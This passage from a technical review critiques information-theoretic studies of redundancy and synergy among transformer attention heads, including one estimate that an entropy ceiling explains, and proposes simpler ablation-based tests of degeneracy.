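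### Published attempts on transformers

Nobody appears to have published values of D_N or the 1999 version of R for the components of a transformer, at least among machine learning preprints. The "functional degeneracy" that Matveev and colleagues measured concerns combinations of weights in small networks. Several recent papers apply related information measures to attention heads, but they measure how heads vary together, not what each head causes.

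The closest attempt is by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They prompted models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families with questions and tasks from six categories, such as grammar, arithmetic and emotional understanding. The models wrote 100-token responses, and at every token the researchers recorded one number per head, the length of its output vector. For a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used expert modules instead of heads. Expert modules are parts of the network that process only some of the tokens.

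They then examined how each pair of heads' current state predicts its next state. Their redundancy score measures the information that either head provides by itself, both now and at the next token. Their synergy score measures the information that only the two heads together provide, both now and at the next token. They averaged each head's scores over all its pairs, ranked the heads on both scores, and subtracted one rank from the other.

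Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while heads in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to redundant or randomly chosen heads.

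These interventions show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not that the heads matter because of synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may matter more for other reasons. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

The scores also differ from R and D_N in ways that matter for backup heads. Activity is measured as the length of a vector, which ignores direction, so a head that writes "Mary" and one that writes "John" can have the same activity. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is a simplification and that they left out the MLP layers. The scores are also computed without a separate output, so two heads can count as redundant even if only one of them affects the prediction.

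The study is limited to pairs because a full decomposition quickly becomes too large as sources are added. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe it as intractable for six or more sources. The number of terms is 7,579 for five sources and 7,828,352 for six. Researchers can calculate only the terms they need, use simpler decompositions, combine results from small subsets, or use a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy, but none of these methods gives the full decomposition for a large set of heads.

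Riedl and Rosas also report that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues defined redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' mutual information. But the methods section of the Urbina-Rodriguez study gives Williams and Beer's definition, so anyone repeating the study would need to check which definition its code uses.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two scores for pairs of heads. It subtracts each head's average redundancy from its average synergy and uses the result to choose which heads to ablate.

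Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, estimated the entropy of pairs and triples of heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. He recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 mathematics problems. In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of about 6.215, which he interpreted as uniform redundancy.

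However, 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy that can be estimated from 500 examples in the units he used. If a head's attention pattern differs on every example, its estimated entropy is 6.215. The joint entropy of two such heads is also 6.215, so the formula gives a mutual information of 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, even if the heads are unrelated. The same limit would make every group of three heads look redundant, which is what Bouchaffra found. His estimates therefore do not show whether the heads share information.

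Bouchaffra also used the estimates to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. He scored each head with a shortened Shapley value that includes the head's own entropy and its mutual information with other heads, but no terms for larger groups. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. When fewer than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. Near the entropy limit, the score depends almost entirely on each head's own entropy, so its success is not evidence of redundancy between heads.

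The word "redundant" has another meaning in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text. The method masks the image or the text and measures how much information from each reaches a head. A head counts as redundant if it carries very little information from either. Such a head may be useless, but that does not mean another head does the same job.

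### Simpler tests

The 2,048 runs in the proposed procedure include every possible ablation of the 11 heads, so a researcher can examine the effects of ablation directly before calculating any information. Single and double ablations alone require only 67 runs per prompt on each task: one with all the heads on, 11 with one head off and 55 with two off.

Suppose that removing head A lowers the IOI score by 0.1, removing head B also lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. If the heads acted independently, the joint loss would be 0.2, so the single removals missed 0.6 of the loss. On repeated tokens, removing A lowers the score by 0.5 and removing B changes nothing. This is good evidence of degeneracy, because the two heads make up for each other on one task and behave differently on another. Removing heads also shows which heads are involved and whether the score rose or fell,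 while R and D_N show neither.

Double ablations can miss losses that appear only when three or more heads are removed. The researcher can find these in the full set of runs by listing the smallest groups of heads whose removal lowers the score. R and D_N are more useful for summarising many such results, for example to compare models of different sizes. That comparison would be fair only if the number of heads, the tasks and the noise relative to the scores were similar.

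Testing parts under several conditions can also prevent a mistaken claim of specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automatic method to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. They repeated the search with groups of tokens that differed in frequency and found 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, which could suggest that the models process common and rare tokens differently. But connections found with only one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

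Searches with the same group of tokens also produced different circuits, which means much of the variation came from the search itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense, since different structures produce the same output. On the functional reading, the circuits are closer to redundant, because the tests found no reliable evidence that they behave differently. The 75 circuits are not independent backups, because they overlap within five models, and damage to a shared core could disable many of them at once.
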